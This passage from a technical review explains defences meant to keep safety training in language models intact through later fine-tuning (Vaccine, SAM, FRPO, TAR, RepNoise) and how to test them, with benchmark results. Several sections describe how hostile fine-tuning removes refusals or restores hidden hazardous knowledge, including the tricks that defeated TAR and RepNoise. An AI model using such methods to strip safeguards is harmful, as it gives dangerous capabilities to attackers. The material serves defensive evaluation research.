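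T-Vaccine applies the shifts only to the layers that matter most for safety, which saves memory. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, reproduced one of T-Vaccine's results, a harmfulness rate of 7% after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on data that was 10% harmful.

Combining Vaccine with Booster helped a little in Booster's own tests, where the average unsafe rate over five dataset sizes fell from 45.1% to 41.2%. A difference this small is hard to trust from single runs. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a small comparison of the two methods and their combination, found that two runs with identical settings retained 20% and 40% of refusals after harmful fine-tuning.

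### Sharpness-aware training

Fine-tuning changes weights, so a developer may prefer to make the model tolerate shifts in the weights themselves. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this. It looks for weights whose surroundings also have a low loss, and machine learning researchers first used it to help models perform well on new data. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning:

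$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

L_forget is low when the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. As with Vaccine, a linear approximation of the loss gives the worst shift, δ = ρ∇L_forget/‖∇L_forget‖. The method then computes an ordinary gradient of L_forget at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights, so each update needs two gradients of L_forget instead of one.

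SAM in effect simulates one step of fine-tuning by an adversary who wants the opposite of what the developer wants. A fine-tuner whose loss is −L_forget would take its first step in the direction δ, so SAM uses a first-order meta-gradient with a one-step inner loop. For small ρ, the shifted loss is approximately L_forget + ρ‖∇L_forget‖, so SAM also penalises steepness, but of the forget loss rather than the harmful loss.

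Fan and colleagues added SAM to negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model to avoid hazardous answers. They tested Zephyr-7B on the biology questions of WMDP, where lower accuracy means more successful unlearning. The larger hostile run in the table used three times as many examples as the smaller one.

| Method | General accuracy (MMLU) | WMDP at release | After the smaller hostile run | After the larger one |
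|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% |
| NPO with random weight shifts | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 60% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% |

SAM protected well against the smaller run, but after the larger one accuracy was more than twice its level at release. Preparing for the worst shift worked better than preparing for random shifts, which fits the argument of Springer and colleagues that fine-tuning does not move the weights in random directions. SAM also preserved more of the unlearning when the fine-tuning data were news, maths problems or film reviews. The radius ρ needs tuning, because 0.001 helped little and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same idea to pre-training.

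### FRPO's objective

The same distance in weight space can change a model's answers a great deal or hardly at all. In February 2026, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, proposed measuring distance by the answers instead. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), belongs to reinforcement learning. Write r(x, y) for the reward that a model receives for answer y to prompt x. The model's distribution over answers is its policy, π. FRPO maximises the reward of the worst policy Q that later fine-tuning could produce within an average KL divergence of ρ:

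$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{with}\quad\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\rho.$$

The β term acts as a retain loss, keeping π close to π_ref, the model from before this stage of training. The limit ρ applies to the average over prompts, so Q may differ a lot on some prompts.

Nobody can search over all policies Q, but the inner problem has an exact solution. Take one prompt and let L(y) = Q(y)/π(y), the factor by which fine-tuning changes the probability of answer y. The reward after fine-tuning is E_π[L r] and the KL divergence is E_π[L log L]. Now put a price λ on divergence (unrelated to the earlier uses of λ) and minimise

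$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L\,r+\lambda L\log L\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]=1.$$

At the minimum, r + λ log L must be the same for every answer. Hence

$$L(y)=\frac{e^{-r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big].$$

The worst policy gives more weight to every answer with a low reward. Substituting log L = −r/λ − log Z cancels the rewards and leaves −λ log Z. Because the problem is convex, choosing the best price recovers the original limit:

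$$\min_Q\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_Q[r]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x)]-\lambda\rho\big\}.$$

Sabbaghi and colleagues choose λ directly instead of ρ. The last term is then a constant, and the objective becomes

$$J_\lambda=-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A smaller λ corresponds to a larger neighbourhood and emphasises bad answers more. As λ grows without limit, the first term becomes the ordinary average reward.

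Suppose that λ = 0.2 and that one policy always earns a reward of 0.8. Its score is −0.2 log e⁻⁴ = 0.8. Another policy earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.9. Its score is

$$-0.2\log\big(0.9\,e^{-5}+0.1\big)\approx0.45.$$

Ordinary training selects the inconsistent policy because its average reward is higher, while FRPO selects the consistent one. The worst policy near the inconsistent one would earn the reward in only about 6% of cases. With λ above about 0.66, FRPO would also select the inconsistent policy.

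When rewards vary little compared with λ, the score is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\text{Var}(r).$$

With λ chosen to suit a given ρ, this becomes E[r] − √(2ρ Var(r)). Var(r) is the variance between answers to the same prompt, because the logarithm is taken separately for each prompt. A model that fails at a problem every time therefore receives no extra penalty for it. The approximation is poor in the worked example, where it gives 0.675 instead of 0.45.

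### From GRPO to FRPO

Sabbaghi and colleagues built FRPO by changing group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on rewards. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G answers and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G r_j.$$

It then makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and the others less likely. It limits how far any token's probability can move in one update, and subtracts the KL penalty. (Many versions also divide A_i by the group's standard deviation, but this one does not.)

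FRPO keeps this procedure and changes the weight on each answer. If the model has not changed since it produced the answers, and leaving aside a small correction, the new weight is

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\frac1G\sum_j e^{-A_j/\lambda}}\right).$$

For large λ this equals A_i, so FRPO becomes GRPO. The 1 in the bracket comes from a baseline that removes most of the noise in the gradient without changing its average. Without the baseline, every answer gets a negative weight, and in the experiments the model's output became gibberish.

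With groups of eight answers and λ = 0.2, if seven answers get a reward of 1 and one gets 0, GRPO gives the failure a weight of −0.875 and FRPO gives it −1.33. If only one answer gets 1, GRPO gives that success a weight of 0.875 and FRPO gives it 0.20. FRPO therefore mainly makes good behaviour more reliable, and it learns more slowly from a rare success on a hard prompt. This suits training refusals better than the early stages of learning a difficult skill.

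The correction concerns the estimate of log Z. The logarithm of an average over a few samples is biased, and small groups often miss rare failures. A model that fails 10% of the time produces a group of eight with no failures 43% of the time. FRPO reduces the bias with the jackknife, which also computes the estimate with each answer left out in turn:

$$\log\tilde Z=G\log\hat Z-\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^G\log\hat Z_{-j}.$$

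With the correction, the bias shrinks as 1/G² instead of 1/G. Leaving the correction out made no visible difference during training, but the model trained without it lost more safety when fine-tuned later.

None of these changes requires more answers or more passes through the model, so a training run takes about as much compute as one with GRPO. Choosing λ takes extra compute, because each value needs its own training run followed by test fine-tuning.

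### How FRPO performed

In the safety experiments, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They rewarded safety on the harmful prompts and helpfulness on the harmless ones, to discourage needless refusals. GRPO models trained on the same prompts were equally safe before later fine-tuning. The researchers chose λ = 0.2 using fine-tuning on Alpaca and kept it for the main comparison on maths problems from GSM8K.

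After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than both the GRPO models and a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breaking. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, they kept more of their refusals than the GRPO models, but their safety still declined, especially for Mistral, and the circuit-breaking model did better. FRPO's advantage over GRPO did not come from learning less, since the Mistral model trained with FRPO scored 56.2% on GSM8K afterwards and the GRPO one 55.5%. The two models also scored similarly on general knowledge, following instructions and coding.

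FRPO's advantage was less clear when the later training was itself reinforcement learning with a reward for helpfulness. Answers became longer and more detailed, including answers to harmful requests. Smaller values of λ preserved more safety but made the models less helpful, so FRPO did not improve both in this setting.

In another experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to preserve mathematical ability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, and MBPP+, a coding test.

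| | GRPO | λ = 10 | λ = 4 | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths before coding | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Maths after coding | 42.3% | 44.5% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 53.6% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Coding after | 62.5% | 62.2% | 61.2% | 62.4% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 61.7% |

With λ = 2, the model kept 22 points more of its maths accuracy than with GRPO and learned coding equally well. This is the strongest result for any method in this group, because the models were practically identical before the coding data and the gap is far larger than the reported error of about 2 points. But that error covers only repeated fine-tuning, and the dip at λ = 0.5 suggests that results also vary between the original training runs. The coding stage used LoRA because fine-tuning all the weights caused a substantial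 loss of maths accuracy in early trials.

The best λ was ten times larger for maths than for safety. Maths rewards also varied about ten times as much, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 compared with 0.05 for safety. In the variance approximation, the right λ for a given neighbourhood is proportional to the reward's standard deviation, so a developer can use that deviation to choose a starting λ for a new reward.

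### Does later fine-tuning stay nearby?

FRPO's guarantee covers only policies within the chosen KL distance. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the divergence on safety prompts during fine-tuning on Alpaca. It grew steadily but stayed moderate because they stopped after one pass through the data. For every λ, the safety reward eventually fell as the divergence grew. GRPO had the highest reward while the divergence was still small, but lost its lead later.

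They also tried a learning rate ten times as high. Divergence grew faster and safety fell slightly further, but helpfulness dropped sharply. They conclude that the assumption holds as long as fine-tuning doesn't overfit, since a customer who pushes a model much further will ruin it anyway. This is a reasonable description of careful customers, but it doesn't establish a limit on divergence, which was still rising and would reach the same level in a longer run at the lower learning rate.

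The maths experiment gives a rough check on the size of the neighbourhood. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then with λ = 2 the worst policy near a model that gets 27% of problems wrong would get at most about 38% wrong, a KL divergence of about 0.03. After fine-tuning on the coding data, the GRPO model got 58% wrong. If the test scores reflect how the models sample answers, that change alone implies a divergence of at least 0.21, so ordinary fine-tuning can move a model several times further than the objective covers. The FRPO model got only 36% wrong, so its training helped, but the guarantee may not fully explain the improvement.

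The choice of prompts for measuring divergence also matters. Springer and colleagues show that the damage to a safeguard depends on how far the model moves on prompts that test the safeguard, which may look nothing like the customer's data. A customer who limits divergence on their own task may not have limited it on harmful requests. FRPO defines its neighbourhood on the developer's prompts, which are the right ones for the guarantee, but the developer cannot control the divergence on them.

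Evidence on whether divergence predicts forgetting is mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence from the original model on the new task predicted forgetting almost regardless of the training method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and data sets, equivalent to an R² of 0.27, and notes that the earlier evidence came mostly from synthetic tasks. So two fine-tuned models at the same KL distance can differ considerably in what they have forgotten.

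A hostile fine-tuner has no reason to keep the model close to the original. They want a large change on harmful prompts, and they can make it while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. When Qi, Panda and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals in six fine-tuning steps, the rise in harmful answers implied a divergence on those prompts of at least 3.3, about a hundred times the 0.03 in the maths example.

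FRPO also largely misses very rare failures. If a model complies with a harmful request once in a million tries, its FRPO score at λ = 0.2 falls by only 0.00003. The training samples will almost never include such an answer, but someone fine-tuning the model later can supply one. The FRPO experiments tested only benign later training, so they provide no evidence of resistance to an attack.

### When to use a neighbourhood

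A neighbourhood objective suits a developer who expects benign fine-tuning but can't predict the data. FRPO needs no examples of the customer's task, and the same λ worked for two quite different tasks, whereas ResAlign's results depended heavily on which runs it simulated. A neighbourhood objective also suits properties for which the developer already has a reward, and large models for which simulated runs would take too much compute.

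A simulated run is the better choice when the developer knows roughly how others will fine-tune the model, or expects runs that change it a lot. Fine-tuning changes a model in particular directions, and only a simulation can show which. A method based on a neighbourhood guards equally against all changes of the same size, so it may give up performance to protect against changes that no customer would make. Enlarging the neighbourhood to cover long runs gives up more performance, and in the FRPO experiments values of λ below the best one preserved less.

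The one-step methods are meant to counter hostile fine-tuning but account for only one step of it, so until long test runs show otherwise, a developer should expect them at most to delay the loss of safety. If the developer also controls the later fine-tuning, old data is easy to mix in. Sabbaghi and colleagues had their models write new answers to 5% of the safety prompts and added these to the maths data. FRPO with this addition preserved more safety than GRPO, with or without SAM.

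## Testing whether a property really survives

Developers usually test a safeguard first, and later tests by others have often given worse results. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts examples and the second counts steps. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples. A fair comparison needs the same model and nearly the same test, and Qi, Wei and colleagues made one for two methods, TAR and RepNoise.

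In 2024, Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise (representation noising), which trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the information that a hostile fine-tuner could build on. They reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR starts from a similar safeguard and then trains it against simulated fine-tuning.

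Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the models that the two teams had released. They mostly used the kinds of fine-tuning that each team had set out to resist, and they checked their procedures with both teams. Both safeguards failed under tests that differed only slightly from the published ones, and the reasons they failed suggest how to test more reliably.

### State which fine-tuning is in scope

A claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning means little unless the tester specifies who does the fine-tuning, on what data, for how long and with what resources. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights, skilled developers train adapters on a single machine, professional teams can retrain every weight, and a few organisations have resources comparable to the original developer's. An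 open-weight release reaches all four groups. A professional team can also remove a safeguard and publish the modified model for everyone else, so the original developer can't set the scope of the tests by what a typical user can do.

Besides fine-tuning, people can change a model by pruning its weights, merging it with other models or altering its internal activations while it runs. RepNoise and TAR were both tested only against fine-tuning. A tester can reasonably leave the other methods out, but should say so.

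A tester should report the length of a fine-tuning run in tokens and computing time as well as steps, because a step on 64 examples uses eight times as much data as a step on 8. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The scope determines what counts as a failure. TAR's published tests included LoRA adapters, which largely broke the safeguard. Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that if an adversary might use adapters, this is a security failure, even if the safeguard withstood many other runs. RepNoise's main tests covered a limited range of learning rates, although its stated scope had no such limit. Testers should write down the scope before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to exclude the runs that broke the safeguard.

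### Vary the fine-tuning widely

Even the choice of training software can change the result. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated RepNoise's tests with the same settings but replaced the original team's code with widely used training software. The protected model became as harmful as the unprotected one, and did so more consistently than with the original code. Fine-tuning also defeated TAR more reliably with the standard software. A safeguard tested with only one implementation may owe part of its success to that implementation.

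A tester can automate much of the variation. *TamperBench*, a toolkit released in February 2026, was used to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds represent ordinary users who fine-tune on harmless data, six involve fine-tuning on harmful data in various forms, and one alters a model's internal activations without changing its weights. For each model and kind of tampering, the team searched over 40 trials for the most damaging settings. The kind that did the most damage overall was the worst for only 14 of the 21 models, so testing only that kind would have underestimated the risk for the other seven.

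Even a large automatic search can miss a weakness that is obvious to someone who understands the method. Qi, Wei and colleagues therefore looked at why TAR had resisted some of the published tests. In those runs, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the fine-tuner's loss jumped. The researchers suspect this changed the weights so much that the model broke. When they stabilised the early steps, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the model recovered most of its accuracy on the biology questions every time.

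Part of TAR's resistance therefore seems to have come from a spike at the start of training. Such a spike can stop a fine-tuner who doesn't expect it, but it doesn't remove any knowledge. Anyone testing a safeguard should plot the loss and the size of the gradient for the runs it withstands. If both shoot up at the start, the tester should check whether the protection depends on that instability.

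The developer's explanation of how a safeguard works also needs a test. If training has removed some knowledge, further training on data without that knowledge shouldn't bring it back. Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on its own retain data, the text whose content it was supposed to keep, and it regained much of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 examples without any harmful questions restored much of its harmful behaviour. Both methods seem to hide information that remains in the model. By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered data did not improve on hazardous biology after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

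This test works only if the data contain none of the missing knowledge. Stray biology texts got into TAR's first retain set, so a tester should search the data before drawing a conclusion.

### Repeat each run with several random seeds

Qi, Wei and colleagues ran three of TAR's published tests five times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. In the original results, two of the tests had left the model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions near chance, and the third had raised it to about 45%. Accuracy varied widely across the repeats, and the highest figure exceeded 60% in all three tests, compared with about 70% for the unprotected model. The published figures all fell within the range of the repeats, so they were genuine results, but another seed could have led to the opposite conclusion.

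RepNoise's original test had no randomness because the code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates in the main test.

How many repeats are enough depends on the claim. If a hostile run succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is

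$$(1-p)^n.$$

When all n runs fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below 1 − 0.05^{1/n}. This limit is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten, and 5% for 59. Five failed attacks therefore don't establish that a safeguard is reliable, because an attack that works almost half the time could also fail five times in a row, and an attacker using it would need only two or three attempts on average to succeed. Five seeds can still be enough to expose an unreliable safeguard, as they were here.

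These repeats vary only the later fine-tuning. The training that installs the safeguard also has random elements, and Qi, Wei and colleagues tested only one or two released models per method. To make a claim about a method in general, a developer needs to train several protected models and test each one. This takes a lot of compute for a method as slow as TAR, so many claims will have to be limited to a single model.

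### Report the worst result beside the average

An average hides the run that a hostile fine-tuner would keep, and it depends on which runs the tester included. The first version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 runs for biosecurity. Twenty of these used the same data with different settings, and only two used adapters, the tool that broke the safeguard. Suppose the two adapter runs raised accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 28%. The average would be 30.6%, which looks close to chance, even though the safeguard would have failed completely against one common tool.

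Testers can group similar runs and report the average and worst result for each kind of fine-tuning, so that ten variants of a weak attack don't count for more than one strong attack. They should also report the number of runs, because the worst result from 40 runs is usually worse than the worst from five, even for the same model.

Chance in the scoring can also exaggerate the worst result. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If 40 equally good models were scored on this test and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on average. Selecting the worst run using one set of questions and scoring it again on another corrects this.

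### Test ordinary abilities and other safety properties

The first TAR model scored near chance on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, which checks only which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's conversation format and read the full answers, the model scored above 45% without any further fine-tuning. It had kept knowledge that the standard format missed.

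Tamirisa and colleagues then released a corrected model, trained without the stray biology texts in the retain set. It no longer scored higher in the conversation format, but it was worse at harmless biology. Qi, Wei and colleagues asked it 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?" and often got garbled text back. They measured the garbling with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one.

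The damage extended well beyond biology. The table shows results at release, before any hostile fine-tuning. In the last two rows, a higher figure means the model is less safe.

| Test | Before TAR | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
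| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The corrected model lost about a sixth of its ability as measured by MMLU, but nearly all of it as measured by GSM8K, because its answers were often nonsense. MMLU alone understates the damage because a multiple-choice question needs only one letter, while a maths problem needs several lines of coherent working. At least some of the tests should therefore require the model to write.

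The last two rows show why a tester should measure safety properties that the method wasn't meant to change. TAR was supposed to remove knowledge about biological weapons, but the corrected model answered more than four times as many of HEx-PHI's harmful requests as the original did. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its refusal training while learning the new safeguard. If so, installing one safeguard weakened another, as a customer's fine-tuning can.

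The same checks are useful after the hostile run. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of Llama models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, so it didn't reveal the damage.

### What a wide search found

For each attack, the search in *TamperBench* reported the most harmful result among those where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search sometimes selected models that had lost much of their ability. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, dropped from 59% to 18%.

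The team scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automatic rater whose scores depend on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. After the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored between 0.86 and 0.93 after shorter searches, so their size did not protect them.

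The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, more than any other defence, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 45% to about 18% before any attack. StrongREJECT also rates the quality of answers, so some of TAR's improvement may come from the model being less capable. CRL, a method related to circuit breaking, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but had no effect on the average after hostile fine-tuning.

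The team itself also applied seven defences to each of three models. With Booster and three others, the average under hostile tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the three models. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. T-Vaccine and CTRL left the Llama models scoring 7% to 9% on MMLU-Pro, and tampering still made them harmful.

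These defences used default settings from the original papers, which may not suit other models. A fair test tunes the defence as well as the attack, so the team also searched for better settings for Booster and TAR. The new settings helped against a much weaker attack, with a short run and few harmful examples, where tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. A method can therefore be useful against small amounts of harmful data in a customer's files and still fail against an attacker.

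The search also gave conflicting results about post-training. In the Qwen3 family, the assistant versions usually ended up less harmful after tampering than the base models they were built from. At 4 billion weights, the assistant version's harmfulness averaged 0.76 under hostile attacks, compared with 0.84 for the base model. In Llama 3, the assistant versions ended up more harmful, most clearly at the smallest size. The two Llama versions refused about equally often after tampering, but the assistant version apparently gave better answers. A single harmfulness score mixes willingness with competence, so a tester who wants to know whether a disposition survived should report refusals separately.

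The *TamperBench* results cover refusals, not missing knowledge, and the main comparison measures ability only with MMLU-Pro. The team justifies this by showing that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least a tenth, scores on each of four other tests did too in 79% to 89% of cases. But this doesn't rule out another ability collapsing while MMLU-Pro scores hold up, which is roughly what happened to TAR's maths.

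### What a single score hides

Most tests measure a model before and after fine-tuning and ignore what happens in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure it every 100 steps of a 500-step hostile run and combine the results in a tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI}=\frac1T\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

S(t) is safety after t steps, defined as the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The paper's formula doesn't divide by the length T, but the published scores make sense only with this division. Multiplying S(t) by C(t) at each step prevents a model from getting a high score by being safe early on and capable later. Measuring throughout also helps because the decline isn't always steady, and models sometimes recover temporarily.

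Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini came first with a score of 0.358, although it has no special protection against fine-tuning. TAR came last, with a score given as 0.145 in the paper's table but 0.161 in its text. TAR averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for general accuracy.

The separate numbers are more informative than their product. A model that guesses at random gets 75% of four-choice questions wrong, so its safety should be 0.75. The TAR model's safety of 0.917 means that it got only about 8% right, well below chance, most likely because it often failed to give a valid answer. The formula counts such failures as safety, but they show that the model was broken rather than ignorant of biology.

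Very different models can also get the same score. A model that knows nothing hazardous, with a safety of 0.75 and a general accuracy of 0.4, scores 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. A much more capable model that answers most of the hazardous questions correctly, with a safety of 0.4 and a general accuracy of 0.75, also scores 0.30.

The integral loses information about timing in the same way. Suppose two models keep a general accuracy of 0.6 throughout. One has a safety of 0.75 for 400 steps and 0.30 for the last 100, while the other stays at 0.66. Both score 0.396, but anyone who completes the run on the first model has recovered nearly all the hazardous knowledge, while the second model hasn't changed. The integral is partly meant to reward delay, which has some value, but an attacker uses the model from the end of the run.

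The integral also depends on how safe and capable a model was at the start, so it doesn't measure resistance alone. A model trained to withstand disturbances of its activations scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for the undefended baseline. Each test had only 100 questions, so this difference is too small to rank the two models. They also had different bases, since the protected model was built on Llama 3 and the baseline was Llama 3.1. Publishing the two curves alongside the integral would avoid most of these problems.

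### Limit the claim to what the test covered

A careful claim states the scope of the tests, the worst result and the method's drawbacks. For TAR, the claim could be that biosecurity accuracy reached 68% in the worst of 26 fine-tuning runs, mostly of 500 steps, and that the safeguard lowered general accuracy by 12.6 points. This is less impressive than "resists fine-tuning", but it lets readers judge whether the method suits their purpose. The claim should also specify what the test measured, because a model can score low on WMDP and still have the knowledge.

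Qi, Wei and colleagues are similarly careful about their own results. They showed that the two safeguards can't durably withstand an adversary who adapts to them, but they acknowledge that these methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, that TAR did make some kinds of fine-tuning less successful, and that later versions may do better.

For a decade, researchers have published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier) at leading conferences, and others have broken them with small changes to the attack. That history is a reason to test carefully whether a safeguard survives further fine-tuning. A developer who is confident in a safeguard should release the model and test code so that others can try to break it.

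### Testing a model before release

If no safeguard survives reliably, a developer who plans to release weights can ask how dangerous the model would be without one. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference the safety gap. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{accuracy on WMDP}\times\text{share of dangerous requests answered},$$

and compare the released model with a version whose refusals they have removed. The requests come from a set of about 1,100 open questions on biological, chemical and cyber attacks, for which they published no answers.

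Most of the released Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 405 billion weights, answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while versions without refusals answered up to 95%. WMDP accuracy was about the same in both versions, but it rose with model size from about 55% to 85%. At 95% compliance, the product of compliance and accuracy would therefore rise from 0.52 to 0.81. Most of the released models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, so the gap between the two versions grew with scale. Testing only the released models would have missed this. Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

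Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a rough proxy. It assumes that a model is as good at dangerous tasks as at harmless exam questions on related subjects. A model that complies with every request but only guesses the exam answers would also score 0.25, so the trend is more informative than the absolute values.

Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI went further and tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to train versions of the model to stop refusing, to perform as well as possible on biology with web browsing, and to solve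 hacking challenges.

Refusals fell to almost zero without a loss of general ability, which confirmed that the safeguard would not survive. The decision to release the model therefore depended on the other two parts of the study. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

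The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's external tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference, and the model never outperformed o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available, but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

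The comparison with other open-weight models may have overstated the relative risk, because those models received no similar fine-tuning and might have scored higher with it. The estimate of absolute risk may have been too low, because the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. A developer's best attempt gives a lower bound on what a determined adversary could achieve, and better methods may raise that bound after release.

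Comparisons with existing models also go out of date. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers by April 2026, so o3 no longer represents the frontier in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each adds little. They expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" level, and that safe releases will then need new approaches, such as training that prevents people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

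Few developers have published such a test. Before Thinking Machines released Inkling in 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, that had reportedly undergone hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The fine-tuned versions provided no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

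The company behind the Inkling test describes training for compliance but not for greater skill in biology or hacking, so the test seems narrower than OpenAI's. The company also gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the result was. But it clearly says that developers can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model.

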